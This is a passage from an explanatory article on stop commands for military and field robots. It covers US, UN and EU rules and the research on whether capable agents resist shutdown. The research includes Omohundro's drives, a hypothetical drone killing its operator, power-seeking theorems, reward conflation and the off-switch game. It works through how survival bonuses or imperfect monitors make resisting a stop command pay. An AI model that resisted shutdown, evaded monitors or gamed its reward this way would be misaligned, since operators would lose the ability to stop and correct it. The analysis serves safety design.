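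The memorandum requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". It also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The armed forces would keep their own stop command.

Commanders have good reason to want manufacturers to get approval before disabling robots remotely, since a supplier could otherwise switch them off in the middle of a battle. But this requirement also weakens a possible backup, because a manufacturer would need approval even if it discovered that a software update had made its robots ignore halt orders.

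Some members of Congress worry about what a rushed revision might contain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, asked the defence secretary what the Pentagon was considering, and told NOTUS that taking humans out of decisions to kill makes it easier to go to war. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expects any policy on this technology to be out of date within about six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, replied that its drafters had made it adaptable and that the military wants reliable weapons anyway. He would still like Congress to write into law the human role in decisions about force. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the definitions over rewriting them completely.

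Human Rights Watch (2023) has more basic objections. It and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic urged the United States to make the reviews transparent, limit the waivers, and support national law and a new treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Human Rights Watch also pointed out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

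The early record of the reviews partly supports the critics. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet required senior review, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Either the exemptions were broad or the armed forces had not tried to build anything that needed approval. The Pentagon has disclosed little about reviews since then.

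Defenders of the 2023 version think it made the process easier to use. One told Breaking Defense that it was "putting in place the mechanics to actually execute these review processes". Horowitz, then still at the Pentagon, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Neither defence addresses whether a stop command works, because the reviews concern a weapon's approval before use.

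### The Senate's draft law

The Senate Armed Services Committee would go further than the directive. On 10 June 2026 it finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets US defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes its main requirements for autonomous weapons and military AI:

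- Human operators must be able to supervise the system, with enough monitoring data to do so.
- The system must include methods for intervention or termination.
- It must have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control.
- It must keep records of how it selected targets.

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law and set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. As described, its requirement for a means of intervention would close an important gap in the directive, which does not rule out autonomous weapons that nobody can interrupt during an attack.

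The draft uses "fail-safe" in almost the opposite sense from drone autopilot makers. PX4's failsafes let the software take over, whereas the Senate's mechanism would give control to a person, presumably when the software fails. The patrol robot could use both, but a manual mode wouldn't help an operator several kilometres away who has lost the radio link.

There is little public data on how often military robots miss or disobey a halt order. An incident repository could help fill that gap, but only if officials counted an unwanted retreat as unintended behaviour. The draft bill also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work as expected, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. NOTUS adds that the bill doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment", so the directive's vagueness on this point would carry over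 into law.

The bill has stalled over disputes that have little to do with robots. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in mid-July 2026 because they objected to the war in Iran. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that the House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 to 212, under a rule that tied it to a disputed bill on voter identification.

In the autumn, the House and Senate still had to agree on the bill's text. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), dated 6 October, went to the leaders of both armed services committees. Congress does not appear to have enacted the bill by early December, so the committee's requirements are not yet law.

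### The talks in Geneva

For more than a century, treaties have regulated how some unattended weapons shut down. A 1907 Hague convention forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control. In effect, this is a lost-link rule that requires the weapon to shut itself down.

A 1996 protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets a stricter rule for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. At least 90% must destroy themselves within 30 days. A backup must deactivate most of the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

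Autonomous weapons have no equivalent rule. After 13 years of discussion, governments agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for them. The Science Diplomat, in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

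The drafts that governments have discussed in Geneva treat deactivation as one safeguard among several. In 2023 the United States, Britain, Japan and several allies proposed draft articles suggesting that self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanisms be built into weapons. A working text that the chair of the expert group has circulated since 2024 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A commander could exercise that control through a stop command, or by limiting the targets, area and duration in advance. The International Committee of the Red Cross asked for more in 2021, recommending rules to ensure effective human supervision and "timely intervention and deactivation".

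Unlike a stop command, a mechanism that deactivates a weapon automatically still works when nobody can reach the weapon by radio, but it may act at the wrong moment. If the patrol robot switched itself off an hour after losing contact, an enemy could disable it by jamming its radio for an hour. A navy or army that had to fit its robots with a self-destruct mechanism would also have less use for self-preservation software that brings them home.

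### Civilian field robots in Europe

The EU's AI Act is more explicit about stopping, but it doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. If a company sells the same robot to farmers and to an army, it has to meet the Act's requirements for the civilian sales.

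These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for AI in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, Article 14 may apply directly to few robots, because lawmakers have been moving the AI requirements for machinery into the machinery rules.

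The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, will probably affect field robots more. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop that works at all times and in every operating mode. The stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and may trigger protective movements where necessary. A robot that sits down before losing power could therefore comply.

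The regulation also covers mobile machines that drive themselves, such as farm robots. Where relevant, they need a supervisory function that lets a person remotely stop them, restart them or move them to a safe position. A machine that a person drives by remote control must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control of it or if no validation signal arrives within a set time. That rule would be hard to meet with a remotely driven robot that retraces its path to regain radio contact, which is normal behaviour in military designs. The regulation excludes machines built specially for military or police purposes, and aviation law sets most of the requirements for drones.

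### When survival conflicts with an order to stop

None of the American or UN texts specifies whether a military robot's survival or a stop command takes priority. Directive 3000.09 uses the word "survivability" mostly in the phrase "cyber survivability", the ability to keep working under cyberattack. The directive requires the armed forces to provide both cyber survivability and clear deactivation procedures, but it has no rule for a robot whose self-protection interferes with deactivation. The Pentagon's 2021 safety guide comes closer, because under it a human commander can always revoke or reassign control.

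The EU Machinery Regulation comes closest to ranking shutdown against self-preservation. It allows a machine to stop more slowly if an abrupt halt would endanger someone, but its emergency-stop rules contain no exception for a machine that keeps moving to protect itself. The makers of a patrol robot guarding a warehouse in France would have to let the operator stop it, even if a burglar were about to smash it.

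The law of armed conflict gives a stop command priority in some attacks. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires forces to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the protocol. A commander could not comply with this rule if an armed robot kept firing to protect itself. The rule doesn't apply to the medics' case, though, because the patrol robot is retreating rather than attacking.

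Under American military law, running away from the enemy is a crime with a maximum penalty of death, so soldiers who receive a lawful order to stay must stay even if they expect to be killed. The threat of punishment can't influence a robot in the same way. Its designers have to build in a ranking between obeying orders and protecting itself, and the patrol robot's operator needs to know which they put first before the shooting starts.

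## The argument that capable machines will resist shutdown anyway

Some theorists argue that almost any goal gives a machine capable of planning a reason to stay on. Engineers and armies, however, mostly assume that a robot protects itself only because somebody designed it to, so the designer can decide how strong the self-protection is and rank a stop command above it. If the theorists are right, leaving out the survival bonus and the damage penalty won't be enough to keep a robot from resisting a stop command.

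### The chess robot

Stephen Omohundro made this argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Ronald Arkin had ended a talk there on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish the talk had been about chess machines. According to the transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could do harm.

Omohundro set out the steps more fully in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). Suppose a robot's only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players, and it picks whichever plan it expects to produce the most wins. It can't win games while unplugged, so a plan that ends with it unplugged scores lower than a similar plan in which it stays on. The robot therefore looks for ways to stay on. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the best-scoring plan may be to kill the roboticist, because a goal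 that counts only chess wins gives no weight to a person's life.

By the same argument, the robot has reason to harden its body, keep copies of itself elsewhere, acquire more computing power and resist changes to its goal. The copies would keep running after an operator shut down one machine. A robot that resists changes to its goal would also resist an engineer who wanted to make it easier to stop.

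In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and described them as present "unless explicitly counteracted". His argument is therefore about what happens by default, and a designer may be able to prevent it.

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means help with so many different goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them, and that survival is one of these means. He called this instrumental convergence. He also argued that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine could have a trivial goal and still have a reason to survive. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, made the same point about a robot on an errand: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

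Omohundro later argued that armies and companies would build such machines even if they saw the danger. *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014) argues that military and economic pressures push designers towards approximately rational systems, the kind in which the drives appear. Omohundro's slides from the same year, *Positive Artificial Intelligence*, quote two American military reports as evidence. According to a 2010 Air Force report, autonomous systems would gain a time advantage over opponents who decide at human speed. A 2011 Defense Department report on ground vehicles described supervised autonomy as the current goal and "full autonomy" as the ultimate one. The quotations show that the pressure existed, but an army can seek a faster robot without giving it a planner that reasons about its own off switch.

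### The drone that never attacked its operator

The best-known military version of the argument is a story that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who led AI testing and operations for the US Air Force, told at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In the story, the Air Force had trained a drone in simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but its operator sometimes told it not to attack, so it killed the operator. The trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communications tower that relayed the operator's orders.

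The story was a thought experiment that Hamilton had described as a simulated test, and news outlets around the world reported it as one. He soon said that he had misspoken and that the Air Force had never run the experiment, and the Air Force also denied running it. The story is therefore not evidence of how drones behave.

It does illustrate how the incentive would work. Suppose ten missile sites remain, each worth 10 points, and the drone expects the operator to forbid three of the attacks. Obeying earns 70 points, and removing the operator's veto earns 100. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator lowers that plan's score to 50, but destroying the tower still earns 100. The trainers would have to think of every way to remove the veto and set a penalty for each.

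A real drone would need much more than a points system to act this way. It would have to represent the operator and the tower in its model of the world, work out that the vetoes come from them, and be able to fire at things outside its target list. It would also have to treat the absence of a veto as permission to attack, because a drone that needs approval for each attack gains nothing by cutting itself off from the person who gives it.

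### What Turner and colleagues proved

For more than a decade, the case for instrumental convergence rested on examples like the chess robot. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) gave the case a mathematical form.

They modelled the world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite list of states, with actions that move the agent between them and a reward attached to each state. An optimal policy collects the most reward possible. They represented shutdown as a state the agent can never leave.

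The result on shutdown applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited time, so only where they end up matters. The numbers in any set of rewards can be assigned to the agent's possible states in different ways. If the agent could stay for good in at least one state other than "off", then at least as many of these assignments make it optimal to end up somewhere other than "off" as make it optimal to end up there.

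Suppose the patrol robot can stay permanently in one of four states: at the gate, on the road, in the depot, or off. Each state earns a different reward of 1, 2, 3 or 4 points. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and "off" earns the most in six of them. In the other 18, an optimal robot stays on. With 100 states, "off" would earn the most in only 1% of assignments.

Turner and colleagues also defined power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals. The power of a state s is:

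POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, including R(s). The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can choose between two places to stay has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers is, on average, higher than a single one. In this sense, staying on gives an agent more power than shutting down.

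The video game Pac-Man illustrates the argument. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions leave thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

The proof has several limits:

- It covers optimal policies, and trained policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal.
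- The environment must have finitely many states, and the agent must always know which one it is in.
- "Most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas designers choose rewards on purpose.

Turner and colleagues acknowledged all of these limits but expected their main conclusions to hold more widely. They wrote that agents of this kind would generally prevent people from deactivating them, "if physically possible".

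Later work relaxed some of the assumptions, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises two examples. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli showed that the tendency extends to many decision-makers that aren't optimal, as long as someone can point them at different goals. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns one of the many goals consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But Turner has since warned against reading the theorems as predictions about trained systems, because a trained policy doesn't necessarily aim at the reward that shaped it.

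### Whether counting goals predicts behaviour

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to counting the ways that values could be assigned to options. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would rob her if the two numbers were swapped. That is little evidence of what the person will do, or even of how easily they could have become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more arrangements of the values that favour crime, but it doesn't make crime more likely. An agent's upbringing or training affects which values it ends up with, and the theorem doesn't account for training.

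Thorstad also reverses the counting argument by replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states that the agent can move among but never leave. If each state amounts to something like counting sheep, Dreamland is about as useful to the agent as being off. Yet if Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could easily fix the problem by adding a Dreamland. The defender could instead reply that a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, but then the number of states is not a good guide to how the agent would treat being off.

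This seems right as a criticism of using the theorem to predict what a particular robot will do. It doesn't affect the simpler argument about a robot whose reward is known, such as the patrol robot, which loses points by powering down for the night.

Another objection is that an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. Thorstad would find more money useful but wouldn't rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. Gallow makes a similar point in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help with many goals, yet few people try to become one, since the attempt takes time and usually fails. Whether a robot resists shutdown would likewise depend as much on what it would give up by resisting and its chance of success as on the value of staying on.

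Gallow also tests the argument on its own terms by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two acts, such as complying with a stop command or resisting it, these desires are equally likely to favour either act, because Sia is as likely to want what complying brings about as what resisting brings about.

The odds change when one of the acts leads to further choices. Suppose Sia can shut down now, or stay on and later pick one of nine other outcomes. She will shut down only if she prefers shutdown to all nine, and if her desires are random, this happens about one time in ten. Gallow therefore agrees with Turner and colleagues that agents tend to keep their options open, but denies that this amounts to self-preservation.

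To show the difference, Gallow has Sia choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random desires that sticks to its plans will usually play. The tendency to keep options open can lead an agent to risk its life.

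Gallow does find a tendency for agents to protect their current desires, and concedes that Sia may therefore resist a shutdown meant to change them. An engineer who halts a robot to install a new planner is shutting it down for that purpose. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute even this reason for resistance in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. They reason that an agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue one of its goals.

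### What engineered self-preservation adds

These arguments concern machines that nobody designed to survive. Designers who add a survival bonus give a machine a direct reason to stay on, and its size is easy to work out. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for each step in which it stays on, and each step counts 1% less than the one before, which is a discount factor of 0.99. Staying on indefinitely is then worth:

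1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

If staying on is worth 100 points to an agent and being off is worth none, the agent gains by blocking a stop command whenever doing so loses it fewer than 100 points, even if it has no task.

A damage penalty can have the opposite effect. Suppose the agent earns nothing for staying on but loses 100 points if something damages it. The risk is 0.1% per step, and damage ends the run. Each step then costs 0.1 points on average, and the value V of staying on satisfies:

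V = −0.1 + 0.999 × 0.99 × V

This gives a V of about −9. Being off is worth zero, so this agent does better switched off and has no reason to block the command. It might even switch itself off.

Most real robots would also receive reward for doing their task, and some could still be damaged after a shutdown. The table adds these cases, using the same discount and the same 0.1% risk of damage in every row with a damage penalty.

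| What the designers reward or penalise | Value of staying on | Value of being off | Most it would pay to block a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival bonus of 1 per step | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Damage penalty of 100 | −9 | 0 | Nothing |
| Damage penalty of 100, task reward of 0.5 per step | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Damage penalty of 100, with a 1% risk per step while off | −9 | −50 | 41 |

In the third row, the robot's reason to resist shutdown comes from its task. Without the damage penalty, staying on would be worth about 45, so the penalty makes this robot slightly easier to stop.

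The fourth row is closer to the patrol robot's situation, since a robot that shuts down under fire can't move out of the way. A damage penalty then gives it a reason to resist the stop. The same applies to a drone whose kill switch makes it fall. Designers can reduce the incentive to resist by making the stopped state safer for the robot, or by not penalizing damage that happens after a valid stop command.

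### Why walking robots don't guard their switches

Engineers who train legged robots by trial and error in simulation often add an "alive bonus" for every time step in which the robot stays upright. In Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated training tasks, the default bonus is 1 point per time step for a one-legged hopper and 5 for a humanoid.

An alive bonus rewards a robot for staying up, so that it has time to learn to walk. Without the bonus, a robot that can't yet walk earns little for moving forward. Training usually penalises large motor efforts and a fall usually ends the trial, so the robot may collect the fewest penalties by falling over immediately. For the same reason, the agent with only a damage penalty was better off switched off.

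With a discount factor of 0.99, which is also common, the hopper's bonus is worth up to 100 points, the same as in the first row of the table. Yet walking controllers trained in this way don't resist being switched off, because they can't sense the off switch or act on it. A typical controller receives joint angles, joint speeds, the tilt of the body and a command such as "walk forward at 1 metre per second", and it outputs target positions for the joints. None of its inputs shows a person reaching for a button, and no joint movement in training ever kept the power on.

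The controller also gives little weight to distant rewards. If it runs at 50 steps a second with a discount factor of 0.99, the next two seconds carry about 63% of the total weight. Once training ends, the controller usually runs without calculating the reward. It repeats what worked in the simulator, where nobody pressed a stop button.

Training could still teach a robot to resist shutdown if the simulator included shutdown. Suppose the simulated power cut came only after the robot had stood still for two seconds, and the robot earned a bonus for each time step before the cut. A policy that kept shifting its feet would collect more reward, so training would favour it. The robot wouldn't need any concept of a switch, but an operator waiting for it to stand still would have trouble shutting it down.

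A planner that directs the walking controller may have much wider access than the controller does. It may plan hours ahead, read messages from the operator and change files on the robot's computer. The language model that controlled Palisade Research's robot dog had access of this kind. A small survival bonus in a planner that can reach the stop system may therefore be more dangerous than a large one in a walking controller.

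### When a means becomes an end

A survival bonus can also ruin a robot's work when nobody is trying to stop it. Designers normally want a robot to survive so that it can finish its job, but the bonus rewards survival whether or not the robot does the job. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that this kind of mistake can turn out very badly.

The example has three states. In the "common" state, the agent earns nothing and usually stays for a long time. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, ε, of reaching the "instrumental goal", where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move to the "terminal goal", which earns a large reward, M, and sends it back to the common state. The best policy is always to keep moving.

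A supply robot near a front line could face the same choice. Loading and driving up take 100 steps on average, so ε is 0.01. The robot then spends one step in a culvert, losing 1 point for the delay, and one step delivering water, which earns 20. A round trip takes 102 steps and earns a net 19 points, or about 0.19 per step.

Now the designers notice that robots using the culvert survive longer and deliver more, so they score the culvert at +1 instead of −1. Under the new scoring, a round trip earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, while sitting in the culvert earns 1 point per step. A robot that maximises its score therefore drives to the culvert and stays there. By the designers' original standard, it earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. Any culvert score above about 0.2, which is 1% of the score for a delivery, has the same effect.

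Marklund and colleagues call this mistake conflation. They define it with three quantities for each state. The true reward, r, is what people want for its own sake. The value, V, measures how much future reward the state leads to under the best policy, compared with the average. The proxy reward, r̂, is what the agent actually maximises. The proxy conflates reward and value if:

c × r̂ + k = (1 − β) × r + β × V

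The constants c and k only change the scale, and c must be positive. The degree of conflation, β, is above 0 and at most 1. If β is 0.01, the proxy is 99% true reward and 1% value. The culvert has a high value because a delivery comes next, so even a small β raises its score.

Their main theorem is that no fixed degree of conflation is small enough to be safe in this example. For any minimum β above zero, if M is large enough and ε is small enough, every policy that maximises the proxy ends up with a true average of −1. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say that their definition is probably too strict to fit real systems exactly. They expect similar trouble in environments with two features:

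- The agent can't visit the states with high reward often.
- The agent can visit some other states often, and these lead to high reward but earn well below the average themselves.

Supply runs fit this description well, but watching a track for hourly points fits it less well. A robot doing that can collect its main reward all the time, so a small bonus for taking cover is less likely to outweigh it.

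Designers can make this mistake without writing a survival bonus. In a common training method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and software infers a reward from their choices. A soldier might prefer a clip of a robot in a culvert to one of a robot on an open road because the first robot is more likely to deliver its load. Standard software treats the culvert itself as the reason for that choice. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of single steps from the same starting point, the inferred reward differs from the value only by a constant.

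Proponents of this argument point to a real case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. In 2018, researchers trained an agent using a reward learned from people. The agent stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there because the learned reward gave it points for being close to the key, and it could collect those points indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues discuss shutdown only briefly, through a hypothetical case in which a person's final goal is for the agent to shut down. If the agent gets some reward for each step towards shutdown, it may stay on to keep collecting it. For example, a robot that earns points for approaching its dock at the end of a shift might stay beside the dock all night. It would look almost obedient, even though it was avoiding shutdown without any explicit reward for survival.

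Unlike a robot that resists being stopped, a robot that hides would probably obey "halt", since it is already standing still, but not "carry on". If the culvert it hides in also blocks the radio, neither order gets through. Designers can avoid some of this by rewarding changes in a robot's state instead of the state itself. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that a bonus for progress leaves the best policy unchanged if losing the progress effectively cancels the bonus. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward is similar, because a robot whose condition stays the same gets no reward.

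### Goals that come with conditions

Some critics think the argument rests on a misunderstanding of what a machine's goal is. An essay from Human Progress argues that people expect machines to want to survive because evolution made people want to survive. Animals have lasting goals that they carry into every situation, while a chess program's goal applies to one game or even one move, and no chess program resists being turned off just before checkmate.

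The essay proposes giving AI systems goals that are conditional and limited in time, such as "do this only while you are running and subject to further instructions". It also suggests that any resistance to shutdown could set the system's reward to zero. It rejects Asimov's Third Law, arguing that an AI should be indifferent to an authorised shutdown.

Omohundro had heard objections like this for years, and in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) he recalls audience members who stood up red-faced and shouting. The chess engine doesn't refute the argument, because it searches only chess positions and its model doesn't include its plug, just as a walking controller's inputs don't include the shutdown button. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, describes self-preserving behaviour as a side effect of pursuing a goal with enough tools and awareness of the situation.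 A chess engine has the goal but lacks the tools and the awareness, so both sides would expect it not to resist shutdown.

The proposed conditions are harder to make work than they sound. The condition "only while you are running" doesn't remove a robot's reason to keep running if its reward adds up over time. The patrol robot already earns points only while it is on, so it earns more the longer it stays on.

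The rule about resistance can also fail. Suppose staying on is worth 100 points, and the designers' monitor catches 80% of attempts to block a stop. The robot gets zero future reward if it obeys or is caught resisting, and 100 points if the monitor misses the attempt. Resisting is therefore worth 20 points more than obeying on average. To remove that advantage, the designers would need a penalty of more than 25 points for getting caught, or a better monitor.

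A planner whose goal is "subject to further instructions" would have no reason to resist a later instruction if it really treated every such instruction as part of that goal. Researchers have proposed several ways to build such a planner, but an engineer can't work out how to write the reward from the phrase alone.

The critics are right that people set a machine's goals, and most robots now in the field probably have goals too narrow for this to matter. But customers also want robots that keep going when something gets in the way. Chin points out that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for long tasks, but one that is too persistent can treat a shutdown order as one more obstacle. A fallen tree and a halt order both keep the patrol robot from watching the track. If the reward counts only the hours it watches, getting around either one increases the reward.

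## Designing agents that accept being switched off

A planner has a reason to look for ways around a halt order if evading the order raises its score. Safety engineers respond by putting the stop in wiring that the planner can't access. But a more capable planner may find another way to prevent the stop, such as interfering with the person who gives the order by radio. Some researchers therefore try to change what the agent gains from staying on, so that it has no reason to look for ways to avoid being switched off.

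Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argue in *Corrigibility* (2015) that penalizing an agent for tampering with its shutdown button is a flawed approach, because it leaves the agent's reason for tampering in place. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. They think designers shouldn't build a system that searches for ways around the penalties, even if the designers expect the search to fail.

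Researchers have proposed several designs that might keep an agent from resisting shutdown. Most assume that the agent's only goal is to complete its task. Builders of field robots may also want the robot to protect itself, so each design has to work with a survival bonus or a damage penalty too.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* models a robot that tries to benefit a person but isn't sure what the person wants. Suppose the patrol robot is considering a withdrawal that is worth U to its operator. The operator knows U, but the robot doesn't. The robot moves first and has three options:

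| Robot's move | Result if the operator would allow it | Result if the operator would switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw without asking, beyond the switch's reach | U | U |
| Propose withdrawing and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot assigns an 80% probability to the track behind it being clear, which would make U 10, and a 20% probability to people sheltering there, which would make U −20. Withdrawing without asking has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10, or 8, because the operator lets the robot withdraw if the track is clear and stops it if people are there. Switching itself off is worth 0, so waiting is the robot's best option.

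Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this in general for an operator who always makes the right choice. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative. The advantage of waiting is the smaller of two numbers:

- the chance that U is positive, times its average size when it is
- the chance that U is negative, times its average size when it is

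In the example, these are 8 and 4, so waiting beats the next best option by 4. The robot benefits for the same reason that free information never makes a sensible decision-maker worse off.

The proof works only if the robot treats the operator's decision as information about U. If the robot assumed instead that the switch went off at random one time in five, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4, or 3.2, and it would do better to disable the switch. *The Veto Variable* makes the same distinction. Its argument that agents will resist shutdown applies to those that treat their goal as settled and human intervention as mere interference, not to those that have good reason to be uncertain about their goal and correctly see people as its source.

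### Adding a survival bonus to the game

The robot in the game has no survival bonus, so this calculation goes beyond the paper. Suppose the designers add a bonus of s points if the robot is still on at the end. Withdrawing without asking is then worth 4 + s. Waiting is worth 8 + 0.8s, because the operator switches the robot off 20% of the time. The robot waits only if s is below 20.

In general, with an operator who switches the robot off exactly when U is negative, the robot defers only if:

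s < E[−U | U negative]

The right-hand side is the average harm that the switch prevents when the operator uses it. It doesn't depend on how likely the harm is. If the robot thought there was a 1% chance that people were behind it, the limit would still be 20.

The limit depends on how serious the harm is, so the operator loses control over minor matters first. A robot with a bonus of 5 would defer to the operator if withdrawing might cause a harm of 20, but it would leave without asking if the worst result were an unwatched track, a harm of 3.

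Operators also make mistakes. Suppose the operator gets the decision wrong 10% of the time in both directions, stopping some good withdrawals and allowing some bad ones. Waiting is then worth 0.72 × (10 + s) + 0.02 × (−20 + s), which comes to 6.8 + 0.74s. The limit on the bonus falls quickly as mistakes become more common:

| Operator's error rate | Value of waiting | The robot waits if s is below |
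|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 + 0.8s | 20 |
| 10% | 6.8 + 0.74s | about 10.8 |
| 20% | 5.6 + 0.68s | 5 |
| 33% | about 4 + 0.6s | about 0 |

A tired operator with a delayed video feed could easily be wrong one time in five. A self-preservation bonus that did no harm in tests with a rested operator could then make the robot stop deferring to the operator.

A damage penalty has a similar effect when the robot is under fire. Suppose, as before, that the robot has a 40% chance of being destroyed if it stays where it is and a 5% chance if it withdraws. With a damage penalty of P, being switched off raises its expected penalty by 0.35P. If the operator never errs, the robot defers as long as 0.35P is below 20, so P has to be below about 57.

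### When the robot is too sure of itself

Even without a bonus, a robot may have good reason not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because its task is already clear and the toddler's choices are poor evidence of whether it is driving well.

A wrongly confident robot would also act without consulting a competent operator. If the patrol robot's operator errs 10% of the time, the robot gains from waiting only if it puts the chance of harm above about 5%. A robot whose software doesn't account for people hiding in ditches might put that chance at 2%, and would then withdraw without asking. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that similar programming errors in an agent's model of what people might want can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

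In later versions of the game, a robot still has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and knows the person is irrational. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the game to any beliefs the robot might hold and to other kinds of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objected that the robot in that version doesn't learn the person's preferences, and rebuilt the game so that it does.

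A robot with no idea what its operator wants can't pick a sensible action to propose, so designers can't solve the shutdown problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified deferred more readily but produced less value, and the loss was greater when they had more actions to choose from.

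The robot may also have another way to find out what it needs to know. If the patrol robot could launch a small drone to look into the ditch, it might gain by disabling the switch and checking for itself before deciding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Soares and colleagues had already described a more extreme case, in which an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction is unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would have reason to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

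The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2025 that an agent might not value learning from people, or might doubt that it would learn their real preferences. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic, arguing that a person's urgent request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. An agent that cares at all about disasters should therefore take the request seriously, even if it doesn't share all of the person's goals.

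### When the robot knows something the operator doesn't

The basic off-switch game assumes that the operator knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown.

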